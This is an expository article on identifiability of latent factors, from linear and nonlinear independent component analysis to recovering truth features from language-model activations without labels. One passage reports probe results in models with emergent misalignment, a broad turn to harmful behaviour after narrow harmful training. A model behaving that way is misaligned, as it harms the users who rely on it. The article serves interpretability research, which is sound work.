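# Identifiability of latent factors, from independent component analysis to truth features in language models

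## Latent factors, identifiability and the truth feature

Identifiability theory is a part of statistics that studies when observed data determine the hidden quantities that produced them. For example, a psychologist may want to infer abilities from test scores, or an engineer may want to recover four signals from four recordings that each mix all of them. Sometimes two very different accounts of the hidden quantities fit the data equally well, and then more data of the same kind do not help.

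Language models raise the same problem. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and several research groups have found that they can tell from these numbers whether a statement is true. They did this using statements that people had already labeled true or false. Whether anyone could find truth in the numbers without such labels is a question of identifiability.

### When data determine hidden factors

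The basic model is x = f(s), where x is the observed data, f is the mixing function, and s = (s₁, …, sₙ) is a list of latent factors (or sources), hidden variables that help to generate the data. In linear independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for recovering independent factors, f is a matrix. The researcher knows neither s nor f, and can only make assumptions about both and look at the distribution of x.

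*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition, in which a model with parameters θ is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. This means that different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations.

Their example is a coin that lands heads with probability θ. A long enough run of tosses reveals θ, so the model is identifiable. A computer could imitate the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" whenever the number is above zero. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. The program prints heads about 84 per cent of the time both with μ = 1 and σ = 1 and with μ = 5 and σ = 5, so no number of tosses can distinguish these two settings.

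Strictly, the definition concerns parameters, not hidden factors. But if f is one-to-one and there is no noise, anyone who knows f can invert it to recover s, so identifying f also identifies the factors. If the observations are noisy, knowing f gives at most a probability distribution over s.

Identifiability is a property of the model given infinite data, not of any estimation method, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress. An identifiable model can still be hard to fit to a finite sample. It is more misleading when an algorithm returns a single answer for a model that is not identifiable, because that answer reflects the algorithm's biases. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) add in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that the usual guarantees that estimates converge to the right value depend on identifiability, even though no finite sample attains it.

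Agreement between training runs does not show that a model has recovered the true factors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes consistency across runs from alignment with the unobserved ground truth. Ten runs may agree on a coordinate that blends two true factors.

### Activations, probes and three kinds of truth

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to run labelled statements through the model, store the activations, and fit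 the weights so that the probe's output, −1 or +1, matches the label.

Such probes find more than surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that see only the words of each statement. On most of the truth data sets, the wording-only classifier performs close to chance. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translation, it has an accuracy of 0.50, while the published probes reached 0.96 on Llama-2-13B and 0.99 on Llama-2-70B.

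It is harder to say what the probes do find. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task from its labels without revealing what the activations encode. The word "truth" is also ambiguous. It can mean what is true, what the model takes to be true, or what someone in the text believes. Alignment researchers want a truth feature to be a component of the activations that tracks whether the model takes a statement to be true. A rival feature tracks something else, such as a character's opinion or the expected answer, but meets the same condition used to search for the truth feature.

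Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated these senses by having models speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They wrote statements that differ in whether they are true today and in whether the character would have endorsed them. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Darwin would have accepted it. They trained linear probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and rescaled the scores so that the average false statement sits at 0 and the average true one at 1.

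After fine-tuning (further training) on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B claimed the character's identity in 98.4 per cent of its replies to identity questions. Yet the probe's score for falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, so the model's answers had changed without a matching change in the probe's scores. In models with emergent misalignment, a broad turn to harmful behaviour after narrow harmful training, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose much more, by 0.28. The historical facts had not changed, so the shift must lie in what the model represents.

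Even so, the probe's scores are hard to interpret. In the fine-tuned model, falsehoods a character would have believed scored 0.43 on average, against 0.86 for truths the character would also have accepted, and fine-tuning contributed very little of that 0.43. Perhaps errors that were once respectable sound more plausible than other errors. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

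Researchers can read truth and opinion separately from a model when they have labels for both, but separating them is difficult without labels. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, fits one set of linear probes to what an all-knowing observer would believe and another to what a story's protagonist believes. Probes can accurately read the protagonist's belief from many of the model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens).

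### A toy example: truth and one opinion

Two factors are enough to show the difficulty. Let t = +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let o = +1 if a named character, say Alice, agrees with it, and −1 if she does not. Both are fair coins, and they are independent, so Alice agrees with half of the true statements and half of the false ones. The activation has two entries:

x = ((t + o)/√2, (t − o)/√2).

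Four points are possible, each with probability one quarter.

| t | o | Statement | Activation x |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | true, and Alice agrees | (√2, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | true, and Alice disagrees | (0, √2) |
| −1 | +1 | false, but Alice agrees | (0, −√2) |
| −1 | −1 | false, and Alice disagrees | (−√2, 0) |

Both entries of x are entangled, meaning that each depends on more than one underlying factor. Someone with truth labels can still recover t exactly with a linear probe that adds the two entries and divides by √2. Subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 gives o.

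Someone without labels sees four equally common points at the corners of a diamond. The three ways to split them into two pairs are by truth, by Alice's opinion and by whether Alice is right. The third split puts (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0) on one side and the remaining points on the other, so no straight line can make it. A straight line can make either of the first two splits, which fit the points equally well, and nothing in the picture shows which of them is truth.

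### Levels of recovery

An ambiguity is a change to the factors that doesn't change the distribution of the observations. Most identifiability results leave some ambiguities, and they differ in how many. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) describes the common levels at which factors can be recovered and shows which levels imply which others.

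Recovery up to an invertible linear map means that the recovered vector is a matrix times the true factors, possibly plus a constant. This is useful if f is nonlinear, because it removes the nonlinearity. It doesn't help in the toy example, where x is already a linear map of t and o.

Block identification recovers a group of factors together, without separating them from one another. If the activation also carried the statement's topic, a block result might separate the topic from t and o but leave t and o mixed in an unknown and possibly nonlinear way. Recovery of all the factors up to a linear map rules out nonlinear mixing but can still mix truth with topic, so neither grade implies the other. Yao and colleagues also define a grade that combines the two, recovery of one group up to an invertible linear map and a constant, which is stronger than block identification alone.

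Recovery up to order and a rescaling of each coordinate implies all of these. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example with three factors z₁, z₂ and z₃, for which a method returns 2z₃, −z₁ and 0.5z₂. Each recovered coordinate depends on one true factor, so the representation is disentangled. A slightly looser grade allows any invertible function of each coordinate in place of the rescaling, and the representation is still disentangled. Factors that take only a few values allow few such functions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, under its restrictions on the mixing and the factors, the factors can be recovered up to reordering the coordinates and relabelling their values. For t and o, this leaves only swaps and changes of sign.

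According to Yao and colleagues, the grade a method reaches depends mainly on its assumptions and much less on the choice of algorithm. The grade needed depends on the use. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well gives the task the same output. A test of whether two variables are independent meets this definition, because rescaling a variable does not change whether it is independent of another. Marking statements true or false requires a higher grade, because the output changes if t and o are swapped or if t becomes −t.

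### Which ambiguities survive

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat activations as the observed data and human concepts as the hidden factors. They prove that an ambiguity can remain only if the assumptions on the factors and the assumptions on the mixing both allow it.

Let τ be a one-to-one change of the factors. If we replace s with τ(s) and f with f∘τ⁻¹, which undoes τ and then applies f, the observations stay the same. The change is therefore possible only if the distribution of τ(s) satisfies the factor assumptions and f∘τ⁻¹ satisfies the mixing assumptions. Any remaining ambiguity comes from changes that meet both conditions.

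Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved an earlier version of the theorem, and Squires and Ravikumar extend it to random mixing, such as mixing with Gaussian noise of a known form. Their theorem requires, roughly, that the mixing is one-to-one apart from a fixed noise step, and that all permitted factor distributions cover the same range of outcomes.

In the toy example, t and o are assumed to be independent fair coins, so their four combinations are equally likely, and they stay equally likely under any of the 24 ways to permute them. One of these permutations keeps t and replaces o with t·o, which is +1 exactly when Alice is right. If any one-to-one mixing is allowed, the factor assumption rules out none of the 24. If the mixing must be linear, only eight remain possible, those that keep or swap the two factors and then keep or flip the sign of each. Linearity narrows the options this much because the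 factors are coins. If they were Gaussian, every rotation would also remain possible, which is why linear ICA requires non-Gaussian factors.

Each such assumption is an inductive bias, a choice in the method or about the data that favours some solutions over others. Richer data, such as auxiliary variables or multiple views, can also rule out more ambiguities. An auxiliary variable is an observed quantity, such as a time segment or the data set a statement came from, that changes the distribution of the factors but not the mixing. Views are several observations that share at least some of their factors. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that, with such data, an ambiguity remains only if it passes the factor test in every segment, or the mixing test in every view.

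### Separating, naming and signing

To find truth in a model's activations, a method has to separate the truth factor from the others, identify which factor is truth, and fix its sign. In the linear version of the toy example, the separation succeeds, and each recovered coordinate is t, −t, o or −o. The distribution of x does not determine which, because t and o have identical roles in it.

Labeling a latent factor as truth therefore requires a property that distinguishes truth from the other candidates, found either in the data or in outside information. Contrast pairs, which present one question with two opposite answers such as "Yes" and "No", are one attempt to provide such a property. However, a feature representing an opinion would pass the same test if it also reversed between the two answers.

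Squires and Ravikumar state the classical result for linear ICA as identifying the factors up to reordering, but the signs are also undetermined, because flipping a factor's sign preserves independence, unit variance and non-Gaussianity. Statisticians usually fix the sign by convention. *Statistical analysis of block structured latent variable models* (2026) does so by specifying whether a factor raises or lowers the answers to certain test items, based on what the factor is supposed to mean. In the toy example, one statement known to be true would be enough to fix the sign of the truth factor, provided that the factors had already been separated correctly and the truth factor correctly labeled.

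With real activations, a probe can fail even when it is trained on labels. *How High Is 0.6?* describes training on statements that one number is larger than another and testing on statements that one number is smaller. The published probe for Llama-2-13B scored 0.07 on the test set, far worse than guessing on a two-way question, and reversing every answer would have made it 93 per cent accurate. The wording-only classifier scored 0.00, so the wording that goes with truth in one data set goes with falsehood in the other. The probe may well have learned this wording factor, in which case its answers were reversed because the wrong factor had been labelled as truth.

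## To 1994: linear mixtures of independent factors

In linear ICA the mixing function is a matrix A, so the model is x = As. We assume that there are as many observed variables as sources, that A is invertible, and that every source has mean 0 and variance 1. Fixing the variance loses no generality, because doubling a source and halving the matching column of A leaves x unchanged, so no data could reveal the original scale.

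### What correlations leave open

When the sources are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of x equals AAᵀ. For four recordings of four signals, A has 16 unknown entries, but the covariance matrix has only 10 distinct entries. Many matrices therefore fit the covariances exactly, and any two of them differ by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

Principal component analysis does not remove this freedom. It finds uncorrelated directions in the data and ranks them by variance. Whitening then rescales these directions so that each has variance 1. The mixing matrix of whitened data is orthogonal, which reduces the number of free parameters for k sources from k² to k(k − 1)/2, or from 16 to 6 for four sources (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). Whitened data stay white under every rotation, so correlations cannot determine the remaining parameters.

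In the toy example the activation is already white. Both entries have variance 1, and their covariance is E[(t + o)(t − o)]/2 = (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Every direction in the plane has variance 1, so principal component analysis cannot single one out. Yet x₁ and x₂ are dependent, because x₁ is zero exactly when x₂ is not, whereas the true factors t and o are independent. Requiring independent coordinates therefore rules out x₁ and x₂, while requiring only uncorrelated ones does not.

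This extra requirement does not help if the factors are Gaussian. The joint density of independent Gaussian variables with unit variance depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves, so the rotated variables are also independent Gaussians. Classical factor analysis has had this problem for decades because it assumes Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that the name "independent component analysis" is slightly misleading, because factor analysis also assumes independent factors and ICA differs from it mainly in assuming that they are not Gaussian.

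### The Darmois–Skitovich theorem and Comon's theorem

Darmois and Skitovich proved the key fact about independence and Gaussian variables in 1953–54. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state it as follows. Let s₁, …, sₙ be independent, non-constant random variables, and form two weighted sums, λ₁s₁ + … + λₙsₙ and μ₁s₁ + … + μₙsₙ. If the sums are independent, every sᵢ with a non-zero weight in both is Gaussian.

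Both t and o have non-zero weights in x₁ and in x₂. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, t and o would have to be Gaussian, but they are coin flips, so x₁ and x₂ are dependent. The same argument rules out every rotation of the true axes except quarter turns, which only swap the factors or change their signs.

Comon used this to prove an identifiability theorem in 1994. If A is invertible and the sources are independent and not constant, the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Because A is invertible, the sources are then also determined up to order, sign and scale.

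*Estimation of Independent Component Analysis Systems* (Starck, 2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose that two mixtures, As and A′s′, have the same distribution. Then s has the same distribution as Cs′, where C = A⁻¹A′. The entries of s are independent, so the rows of C give independent weighted sums of the sources in s′. If a column of C had non-zero entries in two rows, the corresponding source would appear in two independent sums and would have to be Gaussian. If no source is Gaussian, each column of C therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, so C can only reorder the sources, rescale them and change their signs.

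Forré adds a step for the case where exactly one source is Gaussian. The columns for the other n − 1 sources each have one non-zero entry, and these entries lie in n − 1 different rows. The sum in the remaining row therefore consists of the Gaussian source alone. If the Gaussian source also entered another row, the two sums would share it and be dependent, which contradicts the assumption. Forré also shows that only one of the two accounts needs a limit on its number of Gaussian sources, because the other must have the same number.

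The theorem depends on the mixing being linear as well as on the distributions of the sources. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that when the mixing is nonlinear, two variables can be independent even though each still mixes both sources.

### A proof with second derivatives

Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a slightly less general version without relying on Darmois and Skitovich. They assume that the logarithm of each source's density has a continuous second derivative. The question is whether a mixture y = Cs can have independent entries when C does more than reorder and rescale. After whitening, C is orthogonal, and with two sources it is a rotation by some angle θ, apart from a possible sign flip:

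y₁ = cos θ · s₁ − sin θ · s₂ and y₂ = sin θ · s₁ + cos θ · s₂.

A rotation does not change volumes, so the log-density of y is log p₁(s₁) + log p₂(s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are functions of y₁ and y₂. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, the log-density is also a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating such a sum once with respect to y₁ and once with respect to y₂ gives zero. Applying the same two derivatives to log p₁(s₁) + log p₂(s₂) gives

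sin θ cos θ · [(log p₁)″(s₁) − (log p₂)″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

This equation holds if sin θ cos θ = 0. The rotation is then a multiple of a quarter turn, and y₁ and y₂ are the original sources up to order and sign. Otherwise the bracket must be zero everywhere. Since s₁ can vary while s₂ stays fixed, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, and only Gaussian densities have this form.

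If both sources are Gaussian with unit variance, both second derivatives equal −1 and the bracket is zero for every angle, so the equation does not constrain θ. If only one source is Gaussian, its second derivative is constant but the other source's varies, so the bracket is non-zero somewhere and θ must still be a multiple of a quarter turn.

For n sources, the equation requires C D Cᵀ to be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of the n second derivatives. If at most one source is Gaussian, these derivatives all differ at some point, because each non-Gaussian source has a continuous, non-constant second derivative, which takes a whole interval of values. At that point, C D Cᵀ is an eigenvalue decomposition with distinct eigenvalues, which is unique up to the order and signs of the eigenvectors, so each column of C has a single non-zero entry. Two Gaussian sources contribute two equal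 eigenvalues at every point, so their eigenvectors can rotate freely in the plane they span.

The factors t and o take only two values, so they have no density and the proof does not cover them as it stands. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the proof also works with characteristic functions, φ(u) = E[exp(ius)], which exist for every random variable. For a fair coin with values +1 and −1, φ(u) = cos u, and the second derivative of log φ is −1/cos²u. This varies, as the proof requires, from −1 at u = 0 to −2 at u = π/4. For a Gaussian with unit variance, the second derivative is −1 everywhere. At u = 0 it is −1 for every source with unit variance, so variances alone cannot distinguish a coin from a Gaussian.

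### Finding the axes by kurtosis

The central limit theorem suggests a practical way to find the sources. Roughly speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the projections of the data that look least Gaussian should be the sources. A simple measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, E[(X − EX)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3, where σ² is the variance of X. It is 0 for a Gaussian, and its minimum is −2, which X reaches only if it takes two values with equal probability.

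Both t and o therefore have an excess kurtosis of −2. The entry x₁ takes the values √2 and −√2 with probability one quarter each and is otherwise 0, so E[x₁⁴] = 2 and its excess kurtosis is −1. By symmetry, x₂ has the same excess kurtosis. For a direction at angle θ to the t axis, the excess kurtosis is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) = −2 + sin²(2θ). It rises from −2 on the t axis to −1.5 at 22.5 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees, then falls back to −2 on the o axis.

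A search for the most extreme kurtosis will therefore end on one of the two true axes. Forré proves more generally that, among unit-length directions in the space of independent, standardised sources, absolute kurtosis is largest exactly on the axis of a source whose own absolute kurtosis is largest.

The search does not show which axis is truth, because the excess kurtosis is −2 along both. No other statistic would help, because swapping t and o leaves the distribution of x unchanged. If Alice agreed with 90 per cent of the statements, and half of all the statements were still true, the excess kurtosis along o would be about 5.1 and the two axes would differ. The researcher would still have to know that half of the statements are true in order to label one of the axes as truth.

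In some linear models, the order of the sources is identifiable because extra assumptions about A attach each source to a particular observation. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe LiNGAM, a model of cause and effect among observed variables. In its two-variable case, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = b·x₁ + e₂, where the sources e₁ and e₂ are independent and not Gaussian. The matrix that recovers the sources has rows (1, 0) and (−b, 1). If b is not zero, swapping the rows puts a zero on the diagonal, where the model requires ones, so only one order fits. This does not help in the toy example, because neither entry of the activation is tied more closely to truth than to Alice's opinion.

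Nonzero excess kurtosis is also a stricter condition than the theorem requires. Forré describes a variable that takes only three values and still has an excess kurtosis of 0. In the toy example, if about 79 per cent of statements were true, and Alice agreed with about 79 per cent of them independently of their truth, both factors would have an excess kurtosis of 0, and so would every mixture of them. A search by kurtosis would then fail to find the factors, even though neither is Gaussian and Comon's theorem still applies.

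### Estimation from data

According to Starck, early methods usually maximised a measure of non-Gaussianity, often using third and fourth moments. The popular FastICA algorithm also relies on non-Gaussianity.

Maximum likelihood starts from an assumed density pⱼ for each source. The researcher looks for the unmixing matrix W, an estimate of A⁻¹ with rows wⱼ, that maximises

log |det W| + Σⱼ E[log pⱼ(wⱼᵀx)].

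The sum is large when the recovered sources look like draws from the assumed densities. The determinant term keeps the rows from becoming copies of one another, because the determinant would then be zero. At a maximum, each recovered source is uncorrelated with a particular nonlinear function of every other one. This requirement is stronger than ordinary decorrelation, and it lets the method determine the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined.

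In practice nobody knows the densities. Forré works out when the usual iterative algorithm works despite a wrong guess. If the assumed density is proportional to exp(−u⁴/4), which has a flatter top than a Gaussian, the correct solution is stable for two sources with negative excess kurtosis. This includes the coins t and o, although their distributions look nothing like the assumed density. For two sources from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and an excess kurtosis of 3, the correct solution is unstable, and the algorithm can move away from it even from a nearby start.

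The algorithm can stop at a wrong answer even when it is given the exact density of the sources. Forré constructs an example with two sources that have the same density, which has three narrow peaks. A 45-degree mixture of the two is a stable stopping point, and up to scale it is the same mixture that produces x₁ and x₂ from t and o. Comon's theorem still holds, because the entries of the mixture are not independent. The mixture is a local solution that would remain even with infinite data.

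Starck avoids guessing densities by working with the characteristic function of x, which satisfies a particular product formula when the mixing matrix is correct. The method needs no fourth moments and allows sources that, like t and o, take a few values with positive probability, but it is guaranteed to be efficient only for continuous sources. In Starck's simulations, with 150 observations per sample, it outperformed FastICA. Starck also provides a test of whether the data fit the ICA model, which is useful because the estimation methods return an answer even when no independent sources exist. If Alice were well informed, for example, t and o would be correlated and the model would be false.

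### More sources than observations

A language model may well represent more factors than an activation has entries. ICA with more sources than observations is called overcomplete, and it is close to sparse dictionary learning. The mixing matrix A then has more columns than rows and no inverse, so knowing A is no longer enough to determine the sources.

According to Wang and Seigal, Eriksson and Koivunen showed in 2004 that if no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are proportional, regardless of the number of sources. The condition is necessary because two sources with proportional columns always enter x as the same weighted sum, so their separate contributions cannot be recovered from the data.

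Suppose a third fair coin, b, records whether another character, Bob, agrees with a statement, and the activation is (t + b, o + b). The columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two are proportional and no source is Gaussian, so the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scale of its columns. But the activation (0, 0) can come from a true statement that Alice accepts and Bob rejects, or from a false one that Alice rejects and Bob accepts. A quarter of all statements have this activation, and for them t cannot be determined even if A is known exactly.

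A single Gaussian source can make an overcomplete mixing matrix unidentifiable, although it is harmless when A is square and invertible. Wang and Seigal show this for the same three columns by constructing two sets of sources that produce exactly the same distribution of x. The Gaussian source has the column (1, 1) in one set and (1, 2) in the other, and the two sets divide Gaussian noise differently among the sources.

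Their general criterion applies when no two columns of A are proportional and at most one source is Gaussian. A is then identifiable if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, where aⱼ is the jth column of A, equals bbᵀ for a vector b that is not proportional to any column. Here b = (1, 2) is such a vector, since −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ = bbᵀ. The criterion involves only products of pairs of entries because all cumulants of a Gaussian source beyond the second are zero, so its column affects only the covariances.

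For almost every matrix with I rows, the criterion holds if there are at most I(I − 1)/2 sources and fails if there are at least two more than that. So 100 observations allow up to 4,950 sources, one of which may be Gaussian.

### Gaussian noise

Real measurements are usually noisy, so a more realistic model is x = As + e, where e is Gaussian noise that is independent of the sources and can have any covariance matrix. Forré proves that the distribution of x still determines A up to the order and scale of its columns if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two columns of A are proportional. This holds even with more sources than observed variables.

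The distributions of the sources are harder to recover. Suppose a source is a coin flip plus a little Gaussian noise. The distribution of x is the same whether that noise belongs to the source or to e. To rule out this ambiguity, Forré requires the sources to be Gaussian-free, meaning that none is the sum of a Gaussian variable and another variable independent of it. If the columns of A are also linearly independent, the distributions of the sources are identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift, and the covariance of e is identifiable too.

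Every bounded variable is Gaussian-free, so t and o satisfy the condition. The condition also excludes very little, since Forré shows that any random variable splits into a Gaussian-free part and independent Gaussian noise, and that noise can be included in e.

Suppose both entries of the toy activation carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The excess kurtosis is now −1.28 along the true axes and −0.64 along x₁, so a search by kurtosis still finds the axes. But the recovered truth coordinate is t plus noise. Its sign is the best available guess at whether a single statement is true, and that guess is wrong for about 2.3 per cent of statements, however much data the researcher used to find the axis.

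## 1999: nonlinear mixtures

If the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function instead of a matrix, independence no longer determines the factors. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois had found the construction behind this result by 1952. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it slightly in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results* (1999). They showed that essentially any data has infinitely many sets of independent components, which differ by more than order and scale.

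In *Independent Component Analysis* (2001), Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja distinguish two tasks that coincide in the linear case. The task in nonlinear ICA is to find any function h that makes the entries of h(x) independent, while the task in blind source separation is to find the sources that actually produced x. With nonlinear mixing, a researcher can find such a function and still have the wrong sources.

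### The Darmois construction

For two observed variables, the construction has two steps. The first is to replace x₁ by its distribution function,

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),

which is the share of the data whose first entry is at most x₁. Whatever distribution x₁ had, y₁ is uniform on [0, 1], because 30 per cent of the data have a y₁ below 0.3, 80 per cent have one below 0.8, and so on.

The next step is to apply the distribution function of x₂ given x₁,

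y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

y₂ is the rank of x₂ among the data points that have the same x₁. Within each such group, y₂ is again uniform on [0, 1]. Because this distribution is the same in every group, y₂ is independent of x₁ and therefore of y₁.

With more variables, the Darmois construction replaces each new variable with its rank among the points that have the same values of all the earlier variables. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja compare this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each vector the part that the earlier vectors account for. The Darmois construction removes all dependence on the earlier variables, not only correlation. It requires the data to have a density but assumes nothing about how they were generated.

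If the density has no gaps, the steps can be reversed, because y₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and y₂ together determine x₂. The inverse is therefore a possible mixing function, and the model in which it mixes two independent uniform factors fits the data exactly.

### A numerical example

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. If the construction starts from x₁, it recovers the sources. The distribution function of x₁ is the identity on [0, 1], so y₁ = x₁ = s₁. Given x₁, the variable x₂ is uniform between x₁ and x₁ + 1, so y₂ = x₂ − x₁ = s₂.

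The construction can also start from x₂. Values of x₂ near 1 are more common than values near 0 or 2. Its distribution function is x₂²/2 for x₂ up to 1, and 1 − (2 − x₂)²/2 above that. At s = (0.2, 0.6), x₂ is 0.8 and the new first coordinate is 0.64/2 = 0.32. Given x₂ = 0.8, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 0.8, so x₁ = 0.2 has rank 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| Sources (s₁, s₂) | Observations (x₁, x₂) | Starting from x₁ | Starting from x₂ |
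|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.32, 0.25) |
| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.32, 0.75) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 1.4) | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.83) |

Both coordinates in the last column are uniform and independent of each other, like the true sources, but each depends on both sources. The first depends only on the sum s₁ + s₂, so it has the same value for (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2).

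Knowing the distributions of the sources would not reveal the error, because the false sources have the same distributions. The two pairs differ only in how they are mixed. The true mixing function is a matrix, while the false one has x₁ = y₂√(2y₁) and x₂ = √(2y₁) whenever x₂ is at most 1. A researcher who assumes linear mixing can reject the false sources, and Comon's theorem then guarantees the right ones. Without that assumption, the data fit both pairs equally well.

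### Infinitely many solutions

The construction gives different solutions depending on which variable it starts from. Gresele and colleagues note that the order of the observed variables is arbitrary, so reordering them gives another solution. The researcher can also transform the data first. In the example, starting from the average of x₁ and x₂, which equals s₁ + s₂/2, maps s = (0.2, 0.6) to (0.25, 0.4). The researcher could instead start from any other weighting of x₁ and x₂, or from a nonlinear function of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that any such variable could count as an independent component, since the construction always finds a second variable independent of it.

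There are further solutions even after the starting point is fixed. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), which restates the 1999 proof, points to maps of the unit cube to itself that leave the uniform distribution unchanged. In two dimensions, one such map rotates the points inside a circle within the unit square about the circle's centre, by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero towards the circle's edge. Each thin ring turns as a whole, so the points remain uniform over the square and the two coordinates remain independent. But near the centre, each new coordinate mixes both old ones. A similar construction, which turns the factors into Gaussians and rotates them, later became important in work on disentanglement.

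Non-Gaussianity, which solved the linear problem, does not help here. Applying the inverse cumulative distribution function of any continuous distribution to a uniform variable gives the variable that distribution. Transforming each coordinate separately preserves independence, so false factors can have any distributions expected of the true ones.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja also report an argument by Lin that counts the unknowns that independence leaves undetermined. Near any one point, a smooth function is approximately linear, so a matrix A describes the mixing there. As in the proof of linear identifiability with second derivatives, independence requires a certain matrix to be diagonal, which gives n(n − 1)/2 equations for A. If A is the same everywhere, the equations from two points are enough to find it, apart from order and scale. If A changes from point to point, each point adds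 its own unknowns, and n(n − 1)/2 of them stay undetermined. With two factors, one number is free at every point, like a rotation angle that can vary across the data.

The result also removes a useful check on the model. Starck's test can detect when the linear ICA model doesn't fit. But as Gresele and colleagues point out, the Darmois construction returns independent components even if the true sources were dependent. Suppose that Alice in the toy example is well informed, so that truth and her opinion are correlated, and that noise makes the activations continuous. The construction would still return two independent coordinates, and at least one of them would have to depend on both factors. Gresele and colleagues add that, for factors with smooth densities, no other fixed assumption about their joint distribution would make the model identifiable either.

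### The toy example with unrestricted mixing

Without noise, the toy activation takes only four values and has no density, so the Darmois construction doesn't apply directly. The same problem appears in a form that one can count. All 24 relabellings of the four points remain possible when the mixing is unrestricted, and each produces two independent fair coins. Eight of them only swap the factors or flip their signs, so 24/8 = 3 pairs of factors are left that differ in substance:

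| Pair of factors | Meaning | Where truth appears |
|---|---|---|
| (t, o) | truth, and Alice's opinion | first coordinate |
| (t, to) | truth, and whether Alice is right | first coordinate |
| (o, to) | Alice's opinion, and whether Alice is right | only in the product of the two |

All three fit because any two of t, o and to are independent, even though they determine the third. In the pair (o, to), neither coordinate tracks truth. Truth can still be recovered by multiplying o and to, but a linear probe on these coordinates could not read it, because the true statements sit at two opposite corners of a square. A method that recovers independent factors could therefore make truth harder for a linear probe to find than it was in the original activation.

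The number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of factors. If Bob's opinion is a third independent fair coin, there are eight equally likely combinations and 8! = 40,320 relabellings. Only 48 of these merely reorder and flip the factors, so 840 different sets of three factors fit. With four coins, over 54 billion sets fit.

The count depends on the coins being fair. If Alice agreed with 90 per cent of statements, t and to would be correlated, which would rule out the pair (t, to). If, in addition, 60 per cent of statements were true, o and to would also be dependent, leaving only (t, o). Unequal probabilities can therefore identify two binary factors even when the mixing is unrestricted, provided the model restricts each factor to exactly two values. If the model allows continuous factors and the activations have a density, the Darmois construction applies again.

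### Post-nonlinear and conformal mixtures

Researchers already knew in 1999 that some restricted kinds of nonlinear mixing avoid the problem. Taleb and Jutten (1999), in *Source separation in post-nonlinear mixtures*, proved that in general nobody can separate the sources without nonlinear distortion. They then turned to mixtures of the form

xᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ₁s₁ + … + aᵢₙsₙ),

where a matrix first mixes the sources and an invertible function fᵢ then distorts each observation separately. This is a natural model of recordings from imperfect sensors. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja report that, under weak conditions on the matrix and the sources, the remaining ambiguities are usually those of linear ICA, though they call the model restrictive and somewhat arbitrary outside such cases.

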